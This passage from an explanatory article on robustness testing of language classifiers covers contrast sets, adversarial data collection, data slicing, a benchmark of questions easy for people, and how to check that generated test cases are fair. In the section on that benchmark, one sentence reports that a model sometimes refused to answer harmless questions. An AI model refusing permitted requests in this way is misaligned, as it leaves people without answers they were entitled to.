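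Training on similar examples can also raise the score, but a high score after such training may reflect a new shortcut. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, most of the models did very well on HANS. They then left some sentence types out of the added pairs to test whether BERT would generalize to them. It did well on some of the missing types but got 0% on passive sentences that did imply the hypothesis, probably because every passive sentence in the added data had the opposite answer.

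Today's language models still benefit from cues in MNLI. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) deleted all the nouns from 316 newly written test pairs and measured how much of each model's accuracy above chance remained. (If accuracy falls from 93% to 63% and guessing gives 33%, half remains.) Some pairs were in MNLI's style, and others were written to avoid its best-known cues, such as a "not" in the hypothesis that signals a contradiction. All eight language models kept more of their above-chance accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs than on the others.

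### Contrast sets: changing the correct answer

To make a contrast set, an expert edits a test item slightly, usually so that the correct answer changes, and the model has to get both versions right. A classifier that returns the same label for everything fails every contrast set that includes a change of label, even though it passes every invariance test. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) made contrast sets for ten datasets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. In one negative film review, the premise is "promising" and the gags are "copious", but the film "fails miserably" to connect with its audience. In the edited version, the premise is "perfect", the gags are "hilarious" and the film "creates a deep connection", so the correct label is positive. Both versions praise the director's ambition and mention offbeat humour, so those phrases don't indicate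 which label is correct.

The experts first listed the abilities that a dataset was meant to test, then picked items from its test set and edited them with those abilities in mind. Most edits took one to three minutes each, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 items. Sentences that needed a new grammatical analysis took about 15 minutes each.

Gardner and colleagues score a model by its consistency, the share of sets in which it gets the original and every edited version right. The table gives results in per cent on five of the ten datasets for models that were at or near the best available at the time.

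| Task | Original test set | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Whether an argument supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Which of two events came first | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| Whether a sentence fits two photographs | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |

The last column can't be compared between rows because the number of edited versions differs. A film review has one, while a yes-or-no question has almost five on average, and a model is less likely to get six items right than two. The drop from the first column to the second is better evidence of weakness, provided that the edited items are not harder than the originals. To check this, members of the research team answered items that others had written. Their accuracy was almost the same on original and edited film reviews,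 at 94.3% and 93.9%. On one reading-comprehension dataset it fell from 95.2% to 88.4%, so greater difficulty may explain part of the model's drop there.

These models are now old, and newer ones do well on at least one related test, a translation test in which a pronoun's correct form depends on the surrounding text. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports 97% accuracy for GPT-4o when it reasoned first, and at most 66% for NLLB-200, a dedicated translation model.

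### Adversarial data collection: people against the current model

HANS requires a researcher to suspect a shortcut in advance. Adversarial data collection instead pays people to find whatever defeats a particular model. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, built a dataset this way in three rounds. Each round went as follows:

1. A writer received a short passage and a target label: entailment, contradiction or neutral.
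2. The writer composed a statement that fitted the label, and the current model classified it at once.
3. If the model was right, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones.
4. If the model was wrong, two other people labelled the pair. If they disagreed, a third person broke the tie.
5. The researchers set aside some of the confirmed failures for testing, trained a stronger model on the other data and began the next round.

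One passage explains that melee weapons, unlike ranged weapons, are for hand-to-hand combat. The writer's statement was "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model labelled it an entailment, but the writer had meant a contradiction. Two of the three checkers agreed with the writer, and the other chose "neutral".

Over the three rounds, the model disagreed with the writer on 18.5% of statements, but checkers confirmed only about half of these as model errors, or 9.5% of all statements. The confirmed error rate fell from 18.3% in the first round to 8.1% in the second, and was 8.6% in the third, which drew on more varied texts. A RoBERTa model trained on all the rounds got only 53.7% of the combined test set right, compared with about 91% on MNLI.

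*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) reports that GPT-3 was barely above chance on Adversarial NLI in 2020, but later models have done much better. In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis measured 71.4% for GPT-4o, 75.2% for Qwen3.8-27B and 77.9% for Grok 4.7, without training any of them on the task. They did not test the current leading models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, so these figures don't show the best score current models can reach.

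Their noun-deletion test also suggests that collecting data this way removes many shortcuts. The seven language models that answered directly kept 36% to 70% of their above-chance accuracy on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on Adversarial NLI. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept similar shares on both datasets, though the researchers ran it on only 400 items per task.

Dynabench turned the method into a web platform and extended it to sentiment analysis, question answering and hate speech detection. Kiela and colleagues found that people wrote more varied sentiment examples when they edited a real review than when they started from scratch. For hate speech, they hired and trained analysts because judging it depends heavily on context.

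### Slices: finding weak spots in existing data

A large test set may already contain the difficult examples a team needs. A slice groups examples that share a property. In Robustness Gym, a user can define slices in a line or two of code. For example, `HasPhrase(['her', 'she'])` selects texts with those pronouns, and a short custom function can select the 10% of sentence pairs that differ most in length. Testing on slices takes little computing power because each slice can reuse the model's existing predictions.

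In *Robustness Gym*, Goel, Rajani and colleagues (2021) spent three hours testing Salesforce's commercial sentiment model with a member of its team. The team worried most about bias, but performance did not drop on slices for nine identity-related words. It fell by up to 18% on slices for particular topics, by 6% on simulated typos and paraphrases, and by 5% on a public dataset from outside the company. The model did significantly worse on 12 of 172 slices, but the paper does not describe the significance test for this count. At the usual 5% level, about nine of 172 slices would fail by chance even if the model had no weak spots, so the team would need fresh data to know which of the 12 were real.

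A program can also search for slices. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) defines a slice as a combination of feature values, such as "country = Germany and age = 20–30". It introduced a tool called Slice Finder, which favors short combinations because people can understand them. The performance detector in version 2 of Giskard's library searches by default with a decision tree, which divides the data step by step into groups with high and low loss. For a classifier, it uses log loss, or cross-entropy (−log p).

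Here is an invented example with eight film reviews:

| Words in review | Contains "but" | Probability of correct label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | no | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 15 | yes | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 22 | no | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 30 | yes | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 60 | yes | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| 75 | no | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| 80 | yes | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| 95 | no | 0.80 | 0.22 |

The average loss is 0.48. The program tries every possible split and keeps the one that best separates high losses from low ones. Splitting on "but" gives an average loss of 0.79 for reviews with the word and 0.18 for those without it. Splitting at 45 words separates the losses better, with averages of 0.85 for long reviews and 0.12 for short ones. Among the long reviews, "but" is now the best split, with averages of 1.41 with the word and 0.29 without it. The search returns the slice "more than 45 words and contains 'but'". The classifier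 chooses between two labels and gets both reviews in this slice wrong, although its overall accuracy is 75%.

A real slice needs many more than two examples. DataDome's *Using SliceLine to spot ML model errors* applies another slice-finding algorithm to a model that predicts who survived the *Titanic*. The model's log loss was 0.14 overall but 0.50 for a slice of 38 passengers who, among other things, travelled third class, were at least 39.5 years old and had boarded at Queenstown.

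Giskard's detector reports a slice if a measure such as accuracy differs from its overall value by more than a threshold, 0.05 by default. An automatic search tries so many combinations that some will look bad by chance. An experimental setting limits these false discoveries, but it is off by default. Giskard stores each slice as a reusable function (Giskard, *Create data slices*), so a user can check a suspicious slice on new data, such as next month's reviews.

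### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, researchers at Google published a benchmark that combines adversarial collection, edited variants and human checks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measures how reliably leading models answer questions that people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

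The researchers kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They wrote four variants of each question, for instance by renaming things or changing the layout, and kept a variant only if at least one model got it wrong at least once. A variant may have a different answer from the original, so these are not invariance tests. They dropped 64 of the 315 resulting families of questions because fewer than three of four people solved the original question. An audit then removed another 115, mostly because of ambiguous wording or pictures, wrong reference answers, or variants that changed the task. The final exam has 136 families of four questions, 544 in all.

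Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The five best were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The stricter score asks how likely a model is to get a whole family right four times in a row. If it answers c of its six attempts at a question correctly, the chance that four attempts drawn from the six are all correct is

C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. The family's score is the product of this figure over its four questions. Suppose a model makes one mistake in its 24 answers to a family. Its single-try accuracy is 23 ÷ 24, or 96%. Three questions score 1, and the fourth scores C(5, 4) ÷ C(6, 4) = 5 ÷ 15, so the family scores only 33%.

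On this measure, the five best models averaged 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra led with 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 was only 6.6 points behind it on a single try but scored 63.0% here, partly because it sometimes refused to answer harmless questions. About half of the models' shortfall came from questions a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

When one of the 12 best models made an error in a family, it usually failed only one of the four questions, and different models often failed the same one. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three caused few errors. Testing a single wording would probably have missed this.

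Mistakes in visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, made up 73% of the wrong answers. More reasoning helped much less with these mistakes than with text. Lowering Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort reduced its consistency by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 on vision.

The description "easy for people" needs qualification. On the original questions in the final exam, individual participants were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models, and this figure overstates human accuracy because the researchers had removed the questions that people found hardest. The researchers attributed all of the errors to slips by the participants, who worked without calculators or other aids. They did not ask people to answer repeatedly or to solve the variants, so there is no human score to compare with the 86%.

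### Selection bias, wrong labels, leakage and saturation

Selecting items because a model failed on them lowers that model's score by design. In the first round of Adversarial NLI, the opponent was a BERT model, and in the later rounds it was a group of RoBERTa models. The table shows what happened when Nie and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa after training both on the same ordinary data:

| Test set | BERT | RoBERTa |
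|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 86.7% | 90.8% |
| Round 1, collected against BERT | 0.0% | 47.6% |
| Round 2, collected against RoBERTa | 28.9% | 25.4% |
| Round 3, collected against RoBERTa | 28.8% | 22.1% |

RoBERTa is the better model on MNLI but comes second on items that people wrote to fool RoBERTa models. A test set collected against one model is therefore a poor basis for ranking that model against others. Gardner and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping models out of the editing process. Kiela and colleagues collected items against two models with different designs for a fourth round on Dynabench.

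Humanity's First Exam has a milder form of this bias. Sixteen of its 18 models came out after the researchers had finished writing questions, so nobody could have written questions to defeat them. There was still some selection against the evaluated models, because the researchers later used those models' answers in the audit and when they cut each family from five questions to four. If the audit had not flagged a variant in a family, they dropped the one that models got right most often. While writing the questions, the researchers also tried variants on seven models, six from Google and Anthropic and one from OpenAI. This could have given OpenAI's models a small advantage, because newer models may share their predecessors' weaknesses. The exam also does not estimate how often a model fails in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues looked for weak spots.

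The same selection effect partly explains why models scored so low on Humanity's Last Exam when it was released in early 2025. The set contains 2,500 expert-level questions and excludes any that a leading model could answer when the set was being built (University of Sydney, 2026).

Selecting failures also concentrates wrong labels. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have a wrong reference answer, and a model answers 95% of the other 980 correctly. It fails 49 of those 980, and it appears to fail all 20 faulty questions because its correct answers do not match the reference. If a team keeps only the failures, 20 of its 69 questions are faulty, and the share of wrong labels has risen from 2% to 29%.

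*Humanity's Last Exam* told its reviewers that questions which "merely stump models are not necessarily high quality". Even so, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found that 16 of 99 physics questions from the set had reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible. The audit of Humanity's First Exam removed 115 of the 251 families that had passed the human test, which suggests that a less careful team would have left many flaws in.

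Test items can also leak into a model's training data, in which case the model may have memorized the answers. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched a public collection of training text for 13-word sequences from each dataset. They found the source passages for 71% to 72% of the items in the first two rounds of Adversarial NLI, but only 1% to 4% of the longer hypotheses. The passages come from Wikipedia, so the models were probably trained on the articles but not on the hypotheses. They found no sign that models handled damaged inputs better when the source passage was in the training text.

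Less direct checks for leakage can overstate memorisation. In another experiment, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis hid words in paired sentences and had a model restore them. The model restored 43% to 70% of the hidden words, but most of those words also appeared in the other sentence of the pair. When the researchers hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, the model restored 23% to 35%.

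Keeping items private gives better protection. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their questions and withheld the other 432. They published or withheld all four questions in a family together, because a published variant could help a developer train for a withheld one.

Finally, a test set stops distinguishing between models once they all do well on it. According to Kiela and colleagues, this happened within a year to GLUE, a collection of language tasks from 2018. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) reports that language models now score above 90% on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test. Harder questions are one remedy, but stricter scoring can also help. On Humanity's First Exam, the 12 best models score within seven points of each other on a single try but differ by up to 29 points on consistency. A set that all models do well on is still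 useful for detecting when a new version has lost an old ability.

### A procedure for curating a test set

Suppose a shop wants to test a classifier that sorts customers' messages into complaints, refund requests and other matters. It could build the set in six steps:

1. **Source.** Draw one part at random from real messages, to estimate how often the classifier fails in ordinary use. Collect another part from known trouble, such as misrouted complaints, sarcasm and slices with high loss. Report the two scores separately, because the second part says nothing about how common failures are. Remove customers' names and addresses from both.

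2. **Deduplicate.** Delete exact copies and near copies, such as ten messages based on the same form letter. Search the classifier's training data for long word sequences from the remaining messages, and drop any that match. If possible, also keep people who wrote training examples from writing test items. Nie and colleagues reserved some writers for the test set, and their best RoBERTa model scored 49.7% on those writers' items, against 53.7% on the whole set.

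3. **Label.** Have at least two people label each message without seeing the classifier's answer or each other's. For their new test pairs, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis kept only those on which every volunteer's label matched the intended one. This gives clean labels but removes borderline cases, which a shop may want to keep with two acceptable answers.

4. **Review.** Ask another person to settle disagreements. Then recheck the messages that several good models get wrong, since faulty labels collect there. Recheck a random sample of the passes too. A team that corrects labels only where the model failed can raise its score but never lower it.

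5. **Document.** Record where each message came from, when, who labelled it and why it is in the set. If a model's failure put it there, name the model. Add tags such as "sarcasm" or "two requests in one message", so that a later report can show results by type. Robustness Gym automates part of this by recording the source of each slice and the steps that produced it.

6. **Assign a version.** Save the set as version 1.0 and quote that number with every score. If someone later corrects a label or adds a message, save the result as a new version and rerun the old classifier on it before comparing it with a new one. Otherwise, a change in the test could look like a change in the classifier.

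## Checking that a generated test case is fair

Usually nobody has read a generated test case, whereas someone has read every item in a curated test set and decided on its answer. A generated invariance test is fair only if the edit leaves the correct answer unchanged and the input answerable. In "This movie was beyond horrible", a typo in "horrible" meets both conditions if a reader can still recognise the word. Replacing the word with "wonderful" changes the correct answer, and deleting it makes the input unanswerable.

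A generated test case is fair if the edit preserves the correct answer to the task, which can change even when the meaning does not. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier that sorts passages into modern and early modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. An edit can also change the meaning without changing the answer. One edit in RobTest, the toolkit from Chen and colleagues, turns a "comedy" that "I" watch into a "teleplay" that "we" watch. The sentence still calls the show smart and sweet, so the case is fair for a sentiment classifier. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) checks its own edits against this standard, and its LLM judge found five violations in 2,400 cases, including one where an edit split the phrase "greater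 than".

An unfair test case reports a correct response as a failure. Chen and colleagues give the example of a positive review that begins "I love the way that it took chances", in which an attack called BERT-Attack replaced "love" with "hate". The test still expects a positive label, so a competent classifier that changes its label to negative fails, while one that overlooks the verb passes. If 100 of 1,000 cases made from positive reviews reverse the sentiment in this way, a perfect classifier gets a pass rate of 90%, while one that labels everything positive gets 100%.

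The same edit can be fair for one task and unfair for another. Martial and Xiao warn users of Giskard's scanner about capitals that express anger and about repeated question marks. "Hello are you there" is harmless, but "hello???? are you there???" can come across as offensive, so a classifier of offensive tweets may be right to change its answer when the scanner removes the punctuation. If the classifier sorted tweets by topic, changing its answer would be a real fault. So someone who knows the task has to choose the edits before the run.

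### How people judged successful attacks

Unfair cases are especially common among test cases found by search, because search favours edits that change the meaning. Most of the evidence from human evaluations dates from 2020 to 2023 and concerns attacks on small classifiers. Those classifiers are now outdated, but libraries such as TextAttack still offer the attacks.

Morris and colleagues examined two methods, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, that swap words for synonyms until a classifier gives a wrong answer. Both aim to preserve meaning and grammar. People rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the researchers' standard of 4 ("agree"). In one case, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". According to a grammar checker,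 50% of TextFooler's cases and 32% of GeneticAttack's had more errors than the original text. Because the meaning ratings are averages, they do not show what share of the cases changed the meaning.

The researchers then made TextFooler stricter by raising the minimum similarity between vectors to 0.9 for a swapped word and 0.98 for a whole sentence, and by rejecting any edit that added a grammatical error. The average ratings rose to between 3.9 and 4.2, but the attack's success rate fell from 85–95% of inputs to 5–15%, depending on the dataset. Without the word threshold, the success rate rose to 53–87%, while dropping the grammar check added less than two points. Much of the original success had therefore come from words that were not close synonyms. Strict thresholds also throw out some fair edits, so the lower figures probably understate how often the classifiers could be fooled.

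Looser standards can also make one attack seem better than another. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's, but when Morris and colleagues ran both attacks' search methods under the same constraints, GeneticAttack's did slightly better.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) had people check attacks on a larger scale while building *Adversarial GLUE*, a difficult version of the GLUE language tasks. They report in their summary that around 90% of cases were invalid or ambiguous, but programs removed most of these before anyone read them. The programs kept a case only if it fooled all three of the models used for the attacks, although a case that fools only one may be fair. Word-level attacks could alter at most 15% of the words. Five people then labelled each remaining case, and Wang and colleagues kept it if at least four agreed and the majority label matched the original.

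The table follows 100 successful word-level attacks on each task through these stages.

| Task | Removed by programs | Removed because people disagreed | Removed because the label changed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 77.6 | 8.1 | 3.9 | 10.4 |
| Inference between sentences (MNLI) | 80.8 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Inference between sentences (RTE) | 77.4 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 9.5 |
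| Whether a sentence answers a question | 82.1 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| Duplicate questions | 84.7 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 5.0 |

People rejected between 53% and 71% of the cases that reached them. They rejected 22% to 54% of the cases from TextBugger, which misspells important words, and 52% to 83% of those from BERT-Attack, which replaces words with ones suggested by a language model. Some of the rejected cases were probably fair, because when Wang and colleagues tested their annotators on unaltered examples, the majority label was wrong for 5% to 15% of them, depending on the task.

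Any human check of altered test cases needs unaltered ones for comparison. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people about reviews altered by nine attacks. The participants gave 28% of the altered reviews a different label from the original, but they also mislabelled 11% of the unaltered ones. The difference of 17 percentage points is a better estimate of the damage from the edits than the full 28%.

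The participants chose the original label only 55% of the time for two of the attacks, BAE and CLARE, which is close to guessing. For TextFooler they chose it 86% of the time, which was not significantly below their score on unaltered text. Morris and colleagues had used reviews from the same three datasets, and their raters doubted that TextFooler preserved the meaning. Both results can be true, because a reader may notice that a "ride" has become a "motorbike" and still see whether the critic liked the film. So most of TextFooler's cases may be fair for a sentiment test.

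Yet Wang and colleagues' annotators rejected 63% of the TextFooler cases they saw on film reviews. Their rule of four votes in five was stricter, and keeping only the cases that fooled all three models probably concentrated the unfair ones, just as selecting failures concentrates wrong labels. Chen and colleagues' annotators judged even fewer cases valid: 20% for a synonym attack, 25.5% for one that used a language model's replacements and 31.5% for typos. A share of invalid attacks therefore means little unless we know what question the annotators answered and how the cases were selected.

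### Checking each type of edit with perturber

Reading every case takes a lot of work, so a library can instead measure how often each type of edit preserves meaning and let testers avoid the risky ones. In *perturber*, Tran (2026) describes an IBM tool that takes this approach. The tool has 68 perturbations in 11 families and applies one at a time. The formatting family includes tabs and line breaks, the padding family adds spaces, quotation marks or blank lines around the text, and the word-level family includes typos, synonyms and dropped small words.

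Tran gave an LLM judge, Llama 3.3 70B, 313 pairs of original and edited texts and asked it three times about each. The score is the share of pairs that it judged to have the same meaning:

| Edits | Same-meaning rate |
|---|---|
| Formatting | 1.00 |
| Padding | 1.00 |
| Word-level | 0.74 |
| All edits meant to preserve meaning, on average | 0.67 |
| Control group of edits that change the content | 0.15 |

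The control group includes edits that hide an instruction in invisible characters. The group's low score is evidence that the judge did not approve everything.

A judge could still earn a perfect score by approving any two texts that look nearly identical. Tran therefore added a second measure to show how much each edit had altered the text. One candidate was embedding similarity, which compares the two texts' vectors. Its correlation with the judge's verdicts was 0.57, so it would largely have repeated them. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rank the pairs in the same order, −1 means the opposite order, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated.) Tran preferred edit distance, which counts the character changes that turn one text into the other, scaled for length. It correlated more weakly with the verdicts, at −0.37.

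Edit distance overlapped with the judge less than embedding similarity did, but a correlation of −0.37 is too strong to call nearly independent, as Tran does. The median distance was 0.13 for character edits and 0.52 for rewrites by a language model, so the judged changes were not all trivial. Edit distance alone cannot show that a test case is fair. Turning "The shop is now open" into "The shop is not open" changes one character in 20, a distance of 0.05, and reverses the meaning.

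The scores are more a demonstration than a ranking, because all 313 pairs came from six source texts. Some of the judge's verdicts also look doubtful. It accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France", which presumably asks for a reason instead of a name. It made the opposite mistake with edits that reorder the parts of a JSON schema, a formal description of what a program's data may contain. These edits do not change which data is permitted, but the judge often treated them as changing the message. Adding an opening such as "I'm really eager to know" also lowered the scores, although it does not change the answer to the question.

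### What each filter misses

Testers can also filter individual cases, and every filter makes two kinds of error. The rule in the third row of the table keeps a case if several models still give the original answer.

| Filter | Unfair cases it can let through | Fair cases it can reject |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity threshold | Small edits that reverse the answer | Misspellings and free rewordings |
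| Grammar check | Fluent sentences with a new meaning | Typos, slang and missing punctuation |
| Agreement among models | Changes that the models all overlook | Cases that the models all get wrong |
| LLM judge | Changes that the judge overlooks | Odd characters or formats that the judge misreads |
| Human sample | Anything outside the sample | Cases on which readers slip or disagree |

Similarity thresholds can miss edits that replace a word with its opposite. "Love" and "hate" appear in similar sentences, so language models tend to give them similar vectors. Thresholds also penalise deliberate errors. Chen and colleagues cite a review with "chancs" for "chances" and "takke" for "take". Any reader would understand it, and real customers write like this, but a filter based on similarity or fluency might discard it.

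Three filters, based on sentence similarity, grammatical errors and perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model), did not consistently separate the cases that people judged valid from those they judged invalid. The amount of editing was a better indicator, since heavily edited cases were usually less valid. Chen and colleagues therefore report a score at each level of editing and give more weight to the lighter levels. This helps on average, but it cannot catch small edits that change the meaning, such as replacing one letter to turn "now" into "not".

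When every model changes its answer after an edit, agreement among them can't show whether the test case is fair, because the models may share a flaw or the edit may have changed the right answer. Keeping only the cases where models still give the original answer removes many unfair cases, but it also removes the hard cases that are most useful for testing robustness.

Some filters for generated images have a similar gap because they check only whether a new image resembles the classifier's training data. If a generator alters a handwritten 3 until it is a perfect 8, the image passes even though its label is now wrong. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) rejected such filters for this reason and used 364 people instead, two for each image. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) likewise measures separately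 whether an image belongs to the task at all and whether it keeps its original label.

An LLM judge can assess the answer directly, but the result depends heavily on the question it is given. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) uses one to filter reworded instructions. The judge must confirm that the rewording preserves the intent and constraints and neither adds nor removes a requirement. This check is more precise than asking whether two texts are similar, and it suits instructions because losing one condition can change what counts as a good answer.

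Several filters can work in sequence. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, started from 100 arithmetic word problems and had a language model write 5,673 altered versions. For most types of edit, a case had to pass three checks:

1. The numbers needed for the answer are still there.
2. The new text implies the old one, according to a language model.
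3. An LLM judge confirms that the edit is harmless.

The third check is necessary because the second tests implication in only one direction. Suppose a problem says that Sam bought four pens and three pencils, and asks how many items he bought. Adding "He also bought two rulers" keeps both numbers, and the longer text still implies the shorter one, but the answer changes from seven to nine. The judge therefore has to confirm that any added sentence is irrelevant or inessential.

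Of the 5,673 candidates, 4,473 (78.9%) passed. Golsefid did not have people check a sample, but recommends that future work do so. Without that check, we don't know how many of the 4,473 are unfair or how many of the 1,200 rejected cases were fair. The filters may also miss the same problems, since two of the three rely on language models. Checking a small sample by hand takes comparatively little work and can show how far to trust the other filters, although it cannot remove every unfair case from the suite.

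### Correcting a fail rate for unfair cases

A human sample also allows a tester to correct the result. Suppose a model fails 150 of 1,000 cases, a fail rate of 15%. The tester reads the failures and finds that a third of them, 50, are unfair. The other 100 are valid failures, which make up 10% of all cases:

15% × (1 − 1/3) = 10%

LLMorph's false alarms need the same correction, but input checks cannot prevent all of them because some arose when the tool compared two outputs.

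The 10% is not yet the fail rate among fair cases, because the 1,000 cases still include the unfair ones. That rate is

valid failures ÷ (valid failures + valid passes)

To find the number of valid passes, the tester has to read a sample of the 850 passes as well. The result depends on how many of those are unfair:

| Unfair share of the passes | Valid passes | Fail rate among fair cases |
|---|---|---|
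| 0% | 850 | 100 ÷ 950 = 10.5% |
| 10% | 765 | 100 ÷ 865 = 11.6% |
| 30% | 595 | 100 ÷ 695 = 14.4% |

A tester who deletes the 50 unfair failures but doesn't check the passes will report 10.5%, the lowest of these figures. Unfair passes can also hide the classifier's mistakes. If an edit turns a positive review negative and the classifier still labels it positive, the test counts a wrong answer as a pass.

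If the tester reads only some of the failures, the correction is uncertain. Finding 20 unfair cases in a random sample of 60 gives the same estimate of one third, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 23% to 46%. Valid failures would then make up roughly 8% to 12% of all cases.

An LLM judge could read all 150 failures, but its errors would bias the result. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to allow for this when a judge marks answers, and the arithmetic also works for a judge that checks inputs. People first label a sample that the judge has labelled too. From this the tester estimates q₁, the share of fair cases that the judge accepts, and q₀, the share of unfair cases that it rejects. If the judge accepts a share p of all the failures, the share that is really fair is

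(p + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose the judge accepts 95% of fair cases but rejects only half of the unfair ones, and it accepts 80% of the 150 failures. Counting every accepted failure as valid would put valid failures at 12% of all cases. The formula estimates the valid share of the failures as (0.80 + 0.50 − 1) ÷ (0.50 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.30 ÷ 0.45, or two thirds, which brings the figure back to 10%.

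A correction calculated for one model may be badly wrong for another. A stronger model might fail only ten of the fair cases but correctly change its answer on the same 50 unfair ones. Its fail rate would be 6%, and five sixths of its failures would be unfair. Assuming that only one third were unfair, as for the weaker model, would put its valid failures at 4% of all cases instead of the true 1%. The judge's error rates can also differ between models, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against assuming that one set of estimates fits both. The tester should therefore read a separate sample of failures for each model.

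## Scores, thresholds and reports

The same outputs can produce very different scores, even when every test case is fair. The table shows invented labels from a sentiment classifier for ten reviews, first as written and then after three edits. Wrong labels are in bold.

| Review | Correct label | Original | Typos | Capitals | Extra spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | positive | **neutral** | **negative** | positive |
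| 2 | negative | negative | **neutral** | negative | **neutral** |
| 3 | negative | negative | negative | **positive** | negative |
| 4 | neutral | neutral | neutral | **negative** | neutral |
| 5 | positive | positive | positive | positive | positive |
| 6 | negative | negative | negative | negative | negative |
| 7 | neutral | neutral | neutral | neutral | neutral |
| 8 | positive | **neutral** | positive | **neutral** | **neutral** |
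| 9 | negative | **neutral** | negative | **neutral** | **neutral** |
| 10 | neutral | **positive** | **negative** | **positive** | **positive** |

### Four scores from the same outputs

The classifier gets seven of the ten original reviews right, an accuracy of 70%. Each edit has a fail rate, which is the share of reviews whose label changes, and an accuracy drop, which is the accuracy on the originals minus the accuracy on the edited reviews.

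| | Typos | Capitals | Extra spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail rate | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 40% | 60% |
| Accuracy drop | 0 points | 30 points | 10 points |

Typos changed half of the labels but left the accuracy at 70%. Reviews 1 and 2 went from right to wrong, reviews 8 and 9 went from wrong to right, and review 10 went from one wrong label to another. The accuracy drop subtracts gains from losses, while the fail rate counts every change:

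accuracy drop = (right answers lost − right answers gained) ÷ items

fail rate = (right answers lost + right answers gained + wrong answers replaced by other wrong answers) ÷ items

The fail rate therefore cannot be lower than the accuracy drop. Typos changed more labels than capitals did, but someone who saw only the accuracy figures would conclude that typos had no effect.

An accuracy drop can also be reported either in percentage points or as a percentage of the original accuracy. Capitals lowered the accuracy from 70% to 40%, which is a drop of 30 percentage points, or 43% of the original value (30 ÷ 70), so a report of a "30% drop" is ambiguous.

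Two other scores combine results across the edits. The worst-variant accuracy is the lowest accuracy under any single edit, here 40%, for capitals. The share of items the model gets right on every version is only 30% (three reviews), because different edits cause errors on different reviews. This second score is the worst-case accuracy of a search, computed over a short list of edits instead of every allowed one.

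An average score and an every-time score can differ widely for people too. Kelly and colleagues had four people answer each of the 315 candidate questions for Humanity's First Exam. Overall, 80.3% of the answers were right, but all four people were right on only 50.5% of the questions.

Some models and evaluators produce a number instead of a label, so the test needs a rule for how much change is too much. For models that predict a number, Giskard lets the user set the largest acceptable relative change. H2O Sonar reports a "flip" when a score crosses a fixed threshold. In the example in *Perturbations*, the threshold is 0.75 and a hallucination score rises from 0.3 to 0.8 after an edit. A rise from 0.74 to 0.76 would also be a flip, but a rise from 0.10 to 0.70 would not.

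### Comparing free-text answers

Exact-match scoring, which rejects any difference in wording, can make a model look much less robust than it is. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) measured how much accuracy varied when only the wording of the prompt changed. For one model, Gemma 2, the standard deviation was 0.28 when rigid rules were used to find the answer in the output and 0.005 when an LLM judge was used.

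Average accuracy also rose with the judge, which suggests that the rules had been rejecting valid answers. But an overly lenient judge would also raise accuracy and reduce variation, since a judge that accepts every answer reports 100% accuracy with no variation. Stronger evidence is that carefully designed rules, adapted to each prompt, reduced the variation to about the same level as the judge did.

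Two answers can get a high similarity score even if they are worded differently, but they can also get one when they differ in a small, important detail, as edited inputs can. For example, "Take 5 mg twice a day" and "Take 50 mg twice a day" share almost all their words and would probably count as the same answer.

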